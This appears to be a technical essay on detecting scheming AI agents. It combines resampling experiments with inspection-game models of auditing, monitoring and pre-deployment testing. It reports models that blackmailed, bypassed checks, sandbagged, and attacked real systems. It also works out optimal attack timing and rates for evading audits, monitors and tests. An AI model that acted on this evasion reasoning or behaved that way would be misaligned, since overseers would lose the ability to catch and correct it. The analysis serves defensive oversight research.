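Resampling can test whether a stated motive affects what a model does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They cut the reasoning before each sentence, had the model continue 100 times from there, and compared the outcomes with and without the idea the sentence expressed. An idea removed once often reappears later in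 the reasoning, so the researchers kept resampling until it stayed out.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four rounds. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If two outcomes were otherwise equally likely, a change of that size would shift their probabilities by roughly two to four percentage points. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

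The replacement text has to come from the model itself. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences to discourage blackmail, the outcomes hardly changed. When the model generated sentences with a similar meaning from the same point, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail was eliminated. An investigator who used only handwritten edits might wrongly conclude that a thought had no influence.

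Macar and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove the models had no drive for self-preservation, because a motive can shape reasoning without appearing in it. They show how this can happen in another experiment, where they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and picked out 40 cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. If a harmful goal worked in the same way, the reasoning might contain no incriminating sentence for an overseer to find.

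The prompt's instructions may account for much of the blackmail itself. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Hopman and colleagues in which removing one line from the prompt cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86 to 18 percent. The line was an instruction to consider what the model's situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues' prompt contains the same instruction.

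### Removing the incentive

A more direct test of motive is to remove what the model stands to gain and sample its actions again. In one case study, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many errors that the check detects, and these blocked the save. In 13 percent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors.

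The researchers then reduced the number of errors, so that a shortcut would save less work, and the workaround rate fell steadily. When they described the situation and asked what should be done, the model never advised leaving the errors alone. Both results suggest that the model was avoiding effort, not misunderstanding the task. To test for concealment, the researchers let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it were hiding its shortcuts, it should have chosen the narrower review more often after taking one, but it did not. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper that covers the same behaviour, concludes that the preference for less effort is real. It concludes with less confidence that the model did not know it was going against the user's wishes, since the model might have recognised the test or found it confusing.

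Many behaviours have more than one cause, which makes the effect of a single change hard to interpret. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed problems like these in 65 percent of runs, and in none when the review contained only routine material. Removing the ethical concerns alone lowered the rate to 35 percent, and removing several concerns together lowered it to about 3 percent. Moving the company to Sweden by itself lowered the rate only from 65 to 59 percent, but the same change lowered it from 19 to 3 percent once the researchers had removed the stronger influences.

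An edit can also fail to do what the investigator intended. Aditya and Gerson studied DeepSeek R1, which deliberately gave wrong answers on an arithmetic test after reading that high scores would have consequences for it. They suspected that the model took this as an instruction to do badly, so they added a line saying the test was meant to measure its full ability. It still underperformed in 34.9 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent after more thorough changes. An investigator who stopped at the first edit might have blamed a hidden motive. In its reasoning, the model had often noted the new line but argued that the warning about consequences mattered more.

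The number of draws limits what such comparisons can detect. Anthropic automated them in August 2026 with an AI agent that edits prompts and measures each edit over 30 responses. Thirty responses are enough to detect a fall from 86 to 18 percent, but not one from 65 to 59 percent. In the same project, agents that also had tools for reading a model's internal activity predicted the effects of edits no better than agents that read only the transcript.

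### How Anthropic judged intent

In July 2026 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation, a belief stated in their reasoning. In September it revised this view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their own statements. By then its investigators had also questioned the models at many points, re-run them with edited evidence, and examined their internal activity.

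They first checked whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones. They showed new copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1 percent as evidence of the real internet. Since the model could recognise the evidence, simple inability is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

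The model's stated beliefs also had little influence on what it did. The edits that made the setting look more real raised the share of draws in which it said, just before committing to its plan, that the target might be real. That share rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model's actions barely changed. It abandoned its original route only when told outright in a message that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22 percent of continuations.

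Claude Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence, about what it was allowed to do. It knew its target was a real company, and it acted against the target in about 69 percent of re-runs. A record showing that the company had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67 percent. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. This pattern fits a model that thought it had permission, although the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 percent of re-runs. A schemer might also have stopped at an explicit prohibition to avoid exposure, so this result alone does not rule out scheming.

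The evidence about incentives was clearer for the internal research model, which had gone looking for other systems after its assigned target shut down. When the investigators changed its instructions so that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it ended the task every time within four turns of finding the target gone. A model seeking access to other companies' systems for its own purposes would have had less reason to stop.

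Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in trying to finish their tasks. The re-runs support this well because they do not depend on the models' accounts of themselves. Some of Mythos 5's answers raise questions about its honesty. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the investigators told it that operators would not read them, compared with 13 percent otherwise. When it had admitted possible harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time. This could mean that the model adjusts its answers to its audience, but that alone would not show a secret goal.

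The finding that the models had no hidden goals is harder to support. Anthropic trusts the models' written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly, which a scheming model would not do.

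## Auditing a fraction of episodes

A scheming model can lie about its reasons, but it cannot change a finished episode. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) says an audit of the record might include reconstructing the full history, inspecting the logs of the tools the agents used, and replaying episodes under changed conditions. This takes effort, so the overseer audits only a fraction a of episodes. The paper recommends choosing some of them at random, because agents that can predict scrutiny may learn to behave well only when they expect it.

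Audits can limit harm by exposing an agent that attacks, so that the overseer can withdraw it. They may also deter an agent that knows about them. The theory of inspection games deals mainly with deterrence.

### The tax authority's problem

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces another party that has promised to follow a rule but would gain by breaking it. The theory began with arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its later use in accounting, insurance and environmental protection.

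*Mixed and Continuous Strategies* (Rasmusen, 2005) explains the simplest version with tax returns. The authority decides whether to audit a return and the taxpayer decides whether to cheat, and neither sees the other's choice first. Preventing or catching cheating is worth 4 to the authority. Obeying the law costs the taxpayer 1. If an audit costs the authority 2 and the fine for cheating is 10, the payoffs are as follows, with the authority's first.

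| | Taxpayer cheats | Taxpayer obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Authority audits | 2, −10 | 2, −1 |
| Authority does not audit | 0, 0 | 4, −1 |

Whatever fixed choices the authority and the taxpayer make, one of them would do better by switching. If the authority always audits, the taxpayer obeys, and the authority would rather save the cost of the audit. If it never audits, the taxpayer cheats, and the authority would rather have audited.

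The only equilibrium is mixed: each side randomises so that the other is indifferent between its two options. The taxpayer cheats half the time, so the authority earns 2 on average whether or not it audits. The authority audits one return in ten, so the taxpayer loses 1 on average whether it cheats or obeys.

Each side's probability therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. If the fine doubles to 20, the authority audits only 5 percent of returns, and the taxpayer still cheats half the time. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, credit Tsebelis with applying this observation to crime. In their own model, though, a higher fine reduces violations, because the inspector collects the fine and so has more reason to inspect. An AI company that withdraws an agent collects nothing and loses a product. *Audit Games* (2013), which models a hospital checking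 who has opened its patients' records, also assumes that the auditor loses something by punishing.

The same problem can arise when both sides are language models in training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers to check. The penalty for a bad answer is a training update that makes such answers less likely. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty reduces the auditing and leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged, while a higher reward for the auditor improves the solver's behaviour. If the auditor gains 10 for catching a bad answer and loses 1 for each audit and 1 for each false accusation, the solver behaves well 82 percent of the time. Raising the reward for a catch to 100 increases this to 98 percent.

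Agarwal and colleagues note that training will not generally settle at this equilibrium, so they use another algorithm to keep adjusting the rewards. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this approach reduced made-up answers on programming tasks by as much as 52 percent. Human auditors may need similar encouragement, since a team that finds nothing for months has little reason to keep looking hard.

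### When the violator can watch the inspector

An inspector often has to spread a few inspections over a long period. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analyses this problem. One of its examples is a ban on nuclear tests under which an inspector can investigate only a fixed number of seismic events. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves a more general version.

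Suppose there are four periods, one inspection and one intended violation. The violator can see whether the inspector has come. The inspector catches a violation only by inspecting in the same period. An undetected violation gives the inspector −1 and the violator 1, a caught one reverses these payoffs, and both get 0 if no violation happens.

We can solve the game backwards from the last period. Let W(n) be the inspector's average payoff when n periods remain and neither the inspection nor the violation has happened yet. If only one period remains, the inspector can inspect it, so the violator obeys and W(1) = 0. With more periods remaining, the inspector's payoffs from the next choice are as follows.

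| | Violator waits | Violator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | W(n − 1) | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because a violator can violate safely once it has seen the only inspection. If both sides wait, they play the same game with one fewer period.

Let x be the probability that the inspector inspects now. In equilibrium, x makes the violator indifferent between waiting and violating:

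−x + (1 − x)W(n − 1) = x − (1 − x).

Solving for x gives

x = (1 + W(n − 1)) / (3 + W(n − 1)),

and the value of the game is W(n) = 2x − 1. Starting from W(1) = 0, the inspector inspects with probability 1/3 when two periods remain, and the value is −1/3. With three periods the probability is 1/4 and the value −1/2. With four, the inspector inspects first with probability 1/5 and the value is −3/5.

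The violator chooses its probability of acting in the first of four periods, y, so that the inspector does equally well by inspecting or waiting. Inspecting earns the inspector y − (1 − y), and waiting earns −y − (1 − y)/2. These are equal at y = 1/5, so the violator also acts in the first period with probability 1/5. Over the whole game, the violation succeeds 72 percent of the time, the inspector catches it 12 percent of the time, and no violation happens in the remaining 16 percent.

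Before the first period, the inspector has a 1/5 probability of coming in each of the first three periods and a 2/5 probability of coming in the last. With a single inspection and n periods, the value is −(n − 1)/(n + 1). One inspection in 20 periods therefore helps little against this violator, since it raises the value only from −1 to about −0.90.

An overseer usually does not know whether the episodes it skipped contained attacks. Von Stengel's game allows several violations with different rewards. He shows that if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections are left. The inspector therefore does not need to know whether earlier violations succeeded.

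### Announcing the audits in advance

Inspectors do better if they can announce a schedule and are bound to follow it. If Rasmusen's tax authority announces that it will audit a random tenth of all returns, taxpayers gain nothing by cheating. The authority then earns 3.8 on average instead of 2, although it audits no more often than before. It needs the commitment because it has to pay for audits of people it expects to be honest. Without the commitment, it would skip those audits, and taxpayers would expect it to.

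Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Maschler introduced it in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1966), arguing that only the inspector can make such an announcement, because the other party has already promised to obey and cannot openly threaten to break the rule. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that a player who commits to a randomized strategy can always do at least as well as in any equilibrium without commitment. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* (1996) treats credible announcement as the way to turn a theory of detecting violations into one of deterring them.

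In Dresher's game, committing to an inspection schedule in advance changes the violator's behaviour but not the inspector's schedule. Suppose a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one, because it still means the rules have failed. By von Stengel's formulas, an inspector who doesn't commit then loses 0.86 on average over four periods. Violations happen 94 percent of the time, and the inspector catches fewer than a fifth of them.

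If the inspector commits to the schedule above, the violator acts legally as long as the inspection has not been used. It violates only if the inspection comes in one of the first three periods, which happens 60 percent of the time. The inspector's average loss falls to 0.60, even though the inspector never catches a violation.

The violator in Dresher's game behaves well mostly because it can wait, and may soon see the inspector use up the inspection. The chance of an inspection in the first period is only 20 percent, and a violator with a single chance to act would take that risk.

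An AI agent normally cannot see audits, so it has no such reason to wait. Hiding the inspection lowers the violator's average gain over four periods from 0.6 to 0.5, but the violator then acts every time, and the committed inspector's average loss rises to about 0.88. Hidden audits therefore have to be frequent enough to make an attack unattractive in any single episode.

The agent also has to believe that audits take place. In *Audit Games*, the adversary learns the auditor's strategy by observing it or because the auditor publishes it. An agent that remembers nothing from earlier episodes could only read about the audit rate in its instructions or training documents, and it might suspect that the stated rate was false.

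### The deterrence condition

Let V be the agent's gain from an attack that goes undetected, and C its loss if an audit catches it. The overseer audits an episode with probability a, and the auditor recognises the attack with probability r, so the agent's chance of being caught is ar. It expects to gain

(1 − ar)V − arC,

which is negative if

ar > V/(V + C).

Kolokoltsov and colleagues find an equilibrium inspection rate of the same form. In these symbols it is V/(r(V + C)), the rate at which a violator is indifferent between violating and complying. In Rasmusen's example, V is 1, the cost saved by cheating, and C is 9, because a caught cheat ends up 9 worse off than an honest taxpayer. The threshold is again 1/10.

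If V and C are equal, audits deter attacks only if the chance of detection exceeds one half. If 5 percent of episodes are audited, C has to be more than 19 times V when auditors recognise every attack they review, and more than 39 times V when they recognise only half.

The audit rate should be slightly above the threshold. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an authority that commits to audit rates for benefit claims, and assumes that indifferent claimants do whatever is worst for the authority. The paper proves that an exactly optimal rate may then not exist, because the authority can always gain by moving a little closer to the threshold but would lose by reaching it. In this model, larger penalties can only help the authority. Committing to audit rates removes the paradox about fines, which arises when the auditor is free to cut back on audits.

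Das and colleagues also model a case where the fraudulent claimant keeps the payment and pays a separate penalty. This fits audits of AI agents better, because by the time an auditor reads the payroll log, the stolen salary table has already left the company. If the agent keeps V, audits deter it only if ar times the penalty exceeds V. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the agent has to value avoiding the penalty at more than 20V. A penalty smaller than V won't deter the agent even if the overseer audits every episode.

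Detection becomes more likely if the agent attacks repeatedly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises 80 percent of the faults in them. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32 percent in one year and about 69 percent over three. The book concludes that better detection helps more than additional auditors. In the formula, however, raising the audited fraction a or the recognition rate r by a tenth has the same effect, so the advice depends on automated checks being a cheap way to raise r. A faulty control is also still there at the next audit, whereas an AI attack such as the theft of a database table may leave evidence in only one episode. If nobody audits that episode, the evidence may never be found.

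### What can an AI agent lose?

The size of C is less clear for an AI agent than for a taxpayer who has to pay a fine. The agent has no money or liberty to lose, and the overseer's usual sanction is to stop using it.

Withdrawing a model need not destroy it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of those with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 under these commitments in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It also hopes to make past models available again, according to *Model deprecations*. A model that wanted only to continue existing might therefore lose little by being caught, though one that feared changes to its goals might lose more if the overseer retrained it.

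If a scheming model is withdrawn, its main loss is probably whatever it could have done in later episodes. A model that cares only about finishing its current task loses nothing, because the audit comes after the task is over. The threat of withdrawal therefore can't deter that model, however reckless it is.

Von Stengel analyzes a case similar to withdrawal, in which detection ends the game but carries no further penalty. The inspector does best by choosing which periods to inspect at random, with every possible set equally likely. With one inspection in 20 periods, a violator that attempts a violation in every period until it is caught succeeds 9.5 times on average.

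Employers can pay more than the going wage so that a worker who steals risks losing a good job. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* connects employee theft with this theory of efficiency wages. The equivalent for an AI agent is the value it places on its harmless work. That value also determined whether tests before deployment could stop it from attacking.

Even a small value on harmless work can have a large effect in a long deployment. Suppose each episode offers the agent one attack worth 1, and harmless work in an episode is worth 0.01. The agent keeps whatever it gains, but audits catch 5 percent of its attacks, and the overseer withdraws the agent the first time it is caught. If the agent knows how many episodes remain, it compares the gain from an attack with 5 percent of what it could gain later.

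Working backwards from the last episode shows that this agent attacks in each of the last 90 episodes and in none before that. If harmless work is worth 0.1 per episode, it attacks only in the last 47. But if harmless work is worth nothing, it attacks in every episode, however long the deployment. Audits would expose it after 20 episodes on average, so its future attacks are never worth more than 20 in total. Attacking now carries a 5 percent chance of losing them, an expected loss of at most 1, which is no more than the attack gains.

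An overseer that relies on withdrawal should therefore be careful about announcing when an agent will retire. An agent that remembers nothing between episodes can't count them, but it could learn from a date in its context that few remain. Auditing more often near the end can shorten the dangerous period, though in the final episode the agent has no future work to lose.

### Adding resampling to audits

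Audits can limit the harm even from an agent that they fail to deter. The following simple model illustrates how much resampling adds, but it is not a published result. At every step the overseer takes k draws, executes one at random and logs them all. Nobody checks the draws during the episode. Afterwards, the auditors read all the draws from a fraction a of episodes, and the overseer withdraws the agent as soon as they recognise a harmful draw. The attack rate p stays fixed, errors on different draws are independent, and each audit ends before the next episode starts.

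An episode of T steps contains Tp executed attacks on average. It also contains kT logged draws, and an auditor recognises at least one of them as harmful with probability 1 − (1 − rp)^(kT). The chance that an episode leads to withdrawal is a times that. The average number of episodes up to and including the last is 1 divided by this chance, so the expected number of executed attacks before withdrawal is

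Tp / (a[1 − (1 − rp)^(kT)]).

The table gives this number for episodes of 20 steps, with 5 percent of episodes audited and perfect recognition.

| Attack rate (p) | 1 draw per step | 5 draws per step | 20 draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 20.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 22 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| 100% | 400 | 400 | 400 |

For a very rare attacker, the formula reduces to 1/(ark). With one draw per step, all harmful draws run, and audits find one in 20. With five draws per step, the agent produces five harmful draws for every one that runs. Auditors are equally likely to find any of the five, so they can also find attacks that the agent might have carried out but did not.

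More draws do not help against a constant attacker. Every episode already contains 20 executed attacks, so auditing any episode exposes the agent. The first audit comes after 20 episodes on average, and by then the agent has executed 400 attacks.

Audits alone never give an agent that wants as many successful attacks as possible a reason to attack less often. The expected number of attacks keeps rising with p, so the agent will attack on every draw. An agent that attacks in 0.1 percent of draws lasts about 1,000 episodes without resampling and 210 with five draws per step, but it does far less damage in that time than one that always attacks does in 20 episodes.

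If the auditors recognise only half of harmful draws, the rare attacker's totals double to 40 with one draw and 8 with five. The constant attacker's total stays at 400, because an auditor has 20 or more chances to recognise an attack in the same episode. Delay matters much more with the constant attacker, which can execute another 2,000 attacks before the overseer withdraws it if the auditors work 100 episodes behind.

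### Where to spend the effort

The overseer can save the context at each step and take the extra draws later, only in the episodes it chooses to audit. If the model has not changed since, the delay does not affect the chance of exposure in an audited episode. With five draws per step and 5 percent of episodes audited, the average falls from 100 draws per episode to 24, and the agent never has to wait for the extra draws.

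The auditors' time may be harder to save. They read the same number of draws whether they read five per step in 5 percent of episodes or one per step in 25 percent. Both plans limit a model that attacks very rarely to about 4 attacks, but auditing more episodes cuts the total for a model that attacks constantly from 400 to 80. If every draw takes the same time to read, the overseer should audit more episodes before adding draws.

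Extra draws are more useful if they take little effort to read once an auditor understands the context. They also help when the overseer audits every episode. In that case, a model that attacks very rarely executes one attack on average without resampling, but only 0.2 with five draws per step, because the auditors usually find a harmful draw that was never executed.

An overseer would withdraw an honest model that errs in 0.1 percent of draws as soon, on average, as a schemer that attacks at the same rate. Extra draws would shorten the honest model's average deployment from about 1,000 episodes to 210. After finding a bad draw, the overseer may prefer to suspend the agent and take new draws to investigate the cause.

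Stopping frequent attacks requires a monitor that can halt the agent before an action runs. Suppose a weak monitor checks only the draw about to run and recognises 10 percent of harmful ones, and the overseer withdraws the agent at the first recognised attack. A constant attacker then succeeds 9 times on average instead of 400. Because the monitor needs to recognise so few attacks, it can use a high threshold, which should keep false alarms down.

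The same monitor alone would also allow an average of 9 attacks by an agent that attacks rarely. Combined with audits of 5 percent of episodes and five logged draws per step, it allows about 2.6. The monitor does the most to limit an agent that attacks constantly, while the logged draws lower the total for one that attacks rarely.

### A single catastrophic act

An average of 4 attacks, or even 2.6, is tolerable only if the overseer can absorb the damage from each. An audit after the fact can't restore a destroyed database that has no backup or recall a secret that has spread.

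For such acts, the important figure is the chance that an attack runs before the auditors find a harmful draw that was not run. If the auditors recognize every harmful draw they see and the model attacks very rarely, this chance is about 1/(1 + a(k − 1)), where a is the fraction of episodes audited and k is the number of draws per step. With 5 percent of episodes audited and five draws per step, it is 83 percent. Lowering it to 10 percent at the same audit rate would take 181 draws per step. With five draws per step, even auditing every episode would lower it only to 20 percent.

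An agent that wants only one catastrophic act does not need to attack rarely. It can attack on every draw at the first opportunity, and because nobody checks the action before it runs, it is certain to succeed. The threat of later withdrawal also does little to deter it if V is very large, and nothing if the act would prevent the overseer from withdrawing the agent.

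## When the draws are not independent or the model knows more

The attack rates in the earlier sections rest on the assumptions that the agent uses one rate for every draw, with a fresh random choice each time, and that nothing in its context shows whether a draw counts. Both can fail with real agents, because their context changes at every step, they are poor at choosing at random, and some inputs look more like a test than others.

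### A different rate at each step

The agent's context grows as it works, so it can tell step 120 of the payroll task from step 30 and can attack at a different rate at each. All the draws at step 120 still share one rate.

The results for a single step therefore still hold. If the overseer takes five draws, recognises half of the harmful ones and halts the agent at the first it recognises, the agent has at most an 8.2 percent chance of doing undetected harm at that step, whatever its attack rate.

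The agent has a better chance if there are several such steps. Suppose the overseer takes five draws at each of ten steps where an attack is possible, and the agent wants only one undetected attack. Working backwards from the last step gives a best attack rate of 40 percent at the tenth step, 24 percent at the ninth and 6 percent at the first. With these rates, the agent succeeds 15.0 percent of the time. If it couldn't tell the steps apart and had to use the same rate at all ten, it would choose about 11 percent and succeed 14.6 percent of the time, so telling them apart hardly helps.

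With unlimited steps, the agent does best by attacking very rarely. Each step then has a probability p(1 − r) of an undetected attack and about krp of a halt, so the attack comes first with probability (1 − r)/(1 − r + kr). This probability is 17 percent with five draws per step and 9 percent with ten.

The totals for audits also change little, because they depend mainly on how many harmful draws an episode contains. With 20 steps, five draws per step and 5 percent of episodes audited, an agent with an attack rate of 0.5 percent at every step executes about 5.1 attacks before the overseer withdraws it. An agent with an attack rate of 10 percent at one step and zero at the others executes about 4.9.

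Draws at one step do not show how often an agent attacks at another. An agent that attacks 20 percent of the time at one step in 200, and never at the others, has an average attack rate of 0.1 percent. Ten extra draws at one randomly chosen step would expose it about 0.4 percent of the time, while one extra draw at each of ten steps would expose it 1 percent of the time. An overseer who doesn't know which steps are risky should spread the draws across steps, and concentrate them only once a step looks suspicious.

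Tests before deployment lose more of their value than extra draws do. The best attack rate is 1/(N + 1) when the N tests look exactly like the real decision. But an agent working in a company's payroll records may be in a context that no test contained. If it treats that context as a separate decision, the tests give it no reason to hold back there. It can behave well in every test and still attack on every draw at the real step. Extra draws avoid this problem because they come from the real context.

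### Draws that all agree

New random numbers make the draws at one step independent given the context. This independence matters little if the model reaches the same conclusion every time, because its attack rate at that step is then 0 or 1.

Behaviour that looks random across many contexts can be fixed within each one. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had language models play matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries not to. In one version, Google's open model Gemma 4 chose each of its two actions in exactly half of 1,440 replies, as game theory recommends. But it always picked whichever action the prompt listed first, and Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts.

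Replacing a flagged action achieves nothing against an agent like this, since the replacement is the same attack. But because the attack recurs in every new draw, a reviewer can easily confirm it once the overseer has recognised it. Halting also works better than it does against an agent that randomises well, unless the monitor misses that kind of attack.

An overseer can check whether draws from the same step tend to agree by taking several at each of many steps. Suppose it takes five per step and a fifth of all draws are harmful. If each draw independently had a 20 percent chance of being harmful, all five would be harmless at 33 percent of steps and harmful at about one step in 3,000. If the context at each step determined the choice, all five would be harmless at 80 percent of steps and harmful at the other 20 percent.

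### What shared randomness would be worth

The draws at a step resemble a team whose members share a goal but cannot communicate. The standard analysis of such teams playing against an adversary is *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997). Bridge partners, for example, share a score but cannot freely tell each other what cards they hold. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) treats such a pair as one player with imperfect recall.

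Unlike bridge partners, draws from the same context cannot follow different rules. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) use this difference in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* to distinguish absent-minded agents from merely forgetful ones.

An agent succeeds less often when its draws are independent than when it can coordinate them. Suppose the overseer takes five draws, picks one at random to run unchecked, and has people read the other four without error. An attack succeeds only if the draw that runs is harmful and the other four are harmless. With independent draws, the agent does best by attacking on 20 percent of draws, and it succeeds 8.2 percent of the time. If the draws shared randomness, the agent could make exactly one of them harmful and would succeed 20 percent of the time, 2.4 times as often. This ratio is 2 with two draws and never exceeds e, about 2.7,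 for any number of draws.

*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) calls this factor the price of uncorrelation. It can be 1, which means shared randomness doesn't help the team, or as high as m^(n−2) in a game with n players, including the adversary, and m actions each. With five team members and two actions each, the maximum is 16. A scheming model therefore loses only a modest amount by being unable to coordinate its draws, compared with the extreme cases.

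The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) show that the minmax theorem can fail for teams without shared randomness, so it can also matter whether the team or its adversary commits first. In the example, a team that knew the overseer would pick at random could assign one member to attack and succeed 20 percent of the time without randomizing. The draws cannot divide up roles this way as long as they are indistinguishable, so the overseer has to make sure their contexts are identical.

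An overseer who doubts that the draws are independent can use a bound that does without the assumption. Return to the overseer who checks all k draws and halts the agent at any recognised attack. If h of the draws are harmful and the software runs one at random, the chance of undetected harm is

(h/k)(1 − r)^h.

This bound holds however the draws depend on one another, provided the monitor's errors are independent. With five draws, the bound is 10 percent at r = 0.5, compared with 8.2 percent for independent draws, and 4 percent at r = 0.8, compared with 2 percent. Extra draws still help, because the bound keeps falling as k grows.

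### How well language models randomise

The best attack rate is often between 0 and 1, so an agent has to randomise to attack at that rate. Research on randomness in general suggests that current models randomise badly.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 standard distributions. When the models produced 1,000 numbers in a single response, the median model passed a statistical test on 7 percent of the distributions and the best model on 40 percent. When each number came from a separate call, as repeated draws do, ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution. One task was to answer 1 with 70 percent probability and 0 otherwise. In separate calls, seven models were off by about 30 percentage points, roughly the error that always answering 1 would produce.

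Newer models are no better at following stated probabilities. Foster asked six of them, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities ranging from 1 to 99 percent. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely letter. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, compared with the roughly 166 expected if it had followed the instructions.

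A scheming model with this weakness could not carry out the plans in the earlier sections. It would never attack if it aimed for a rate of 40 percent against five draws or 10 percent against nine tests, and it would attack every time if it aimed for 69 percent.

The models can often work out the correct mix of actions but fail to follow it. Foster read 20 of Haiku's replies in one role of the matching game, and in all of them Haiku worked out the correct mix and then argued for a single action. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with biased coins. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, was good at judging whether 100 flips came from a coin with a given bias, but poor at producing such flips. The flips it produced were off by an average of 25 percentage points across 101 biases with one wording of the request, and 12 with another. Longer reasoning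 did not reliably reduce the errors of the models tested.

Giving a model random numbers from an outside source largely solves the problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models could convert random numbers they received into a requested distribution, though they could not sample from it directly. The models Foster tested also came close to the stated probabilities once they had a random number tool. An agent that called such a tool before a harmful action would leave the call in its logs.

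When models can see their earlier choices, the pattern of their choices changes but does not become random. When Foster showed the models their own previous answers and asked for an even split, five of the six switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. When asked to choose a letter with a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected by chance. An agent can see the actions it has executed, so any attacks might be similarly regular from step to step. It cannot balance the draws within a single step in this way, because it never sees the other draws.

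An overseer should not count on this weakness. A model can have an intermediate attack rate without choosing one, as Claude Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's re-runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how this happens. The software samples slightly different tokens in each run, and the agent's later reasoning and tool calls amplify the differences into different plans. The overseer can partly control this variation through the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. Extra draws have to use the same temperature as the original, or they will measure a different rate.

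Training could also remove the weakness. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports earlier findings that aligned models randomise worse than the base models they come from, which suggests that part of the problem comes from how developers train them. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues trained 12 models on synthetic requests for random numbers. This cut the models' sampling errors by a median factor of two to four, including on distributions not in the training data, though some models became worse at arithmetic. The limits on harm in the earlier sections hold whether or not a model randomises well.

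### Signs that reveal a test

Suppose an agent occasionally finds what Kovařík and colleagues call a smoking gun, a sign that can appear only in a test or only in real use. Other inputs give it no information about which setting it is in. A misaligned agent then behaves well whenever it sees a sign of a test and attacks whenever it sees a sign of real use. When it sees neither, its behavior depends on how common each sign is.

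The table applies a formula by Chen and colleagues to an agent that gains nothing from harmless work. The overseer recognises every attack in a test and deploys the agent only if the test contains none.

| Signs available to the agent | Passes 9 tests | Then attacks in | Passes 999 tests | Then attacks in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 10% of uses | 37% | 0.1% of uses |
| In half of tests | 39% | 20% | 37% | 0.2% |
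| In 1% of real uses | 42% | 10% | 100% | 1% |
| In 10% of real uses | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

An agent that recognises some tests weakens testing in the same way as a monitor that misses some attacks. If the agent recognises half of the tests, the overseer can catch it only in the other half, so its best attack rate doubles. The overseer can make up for this by running twice as many tests.

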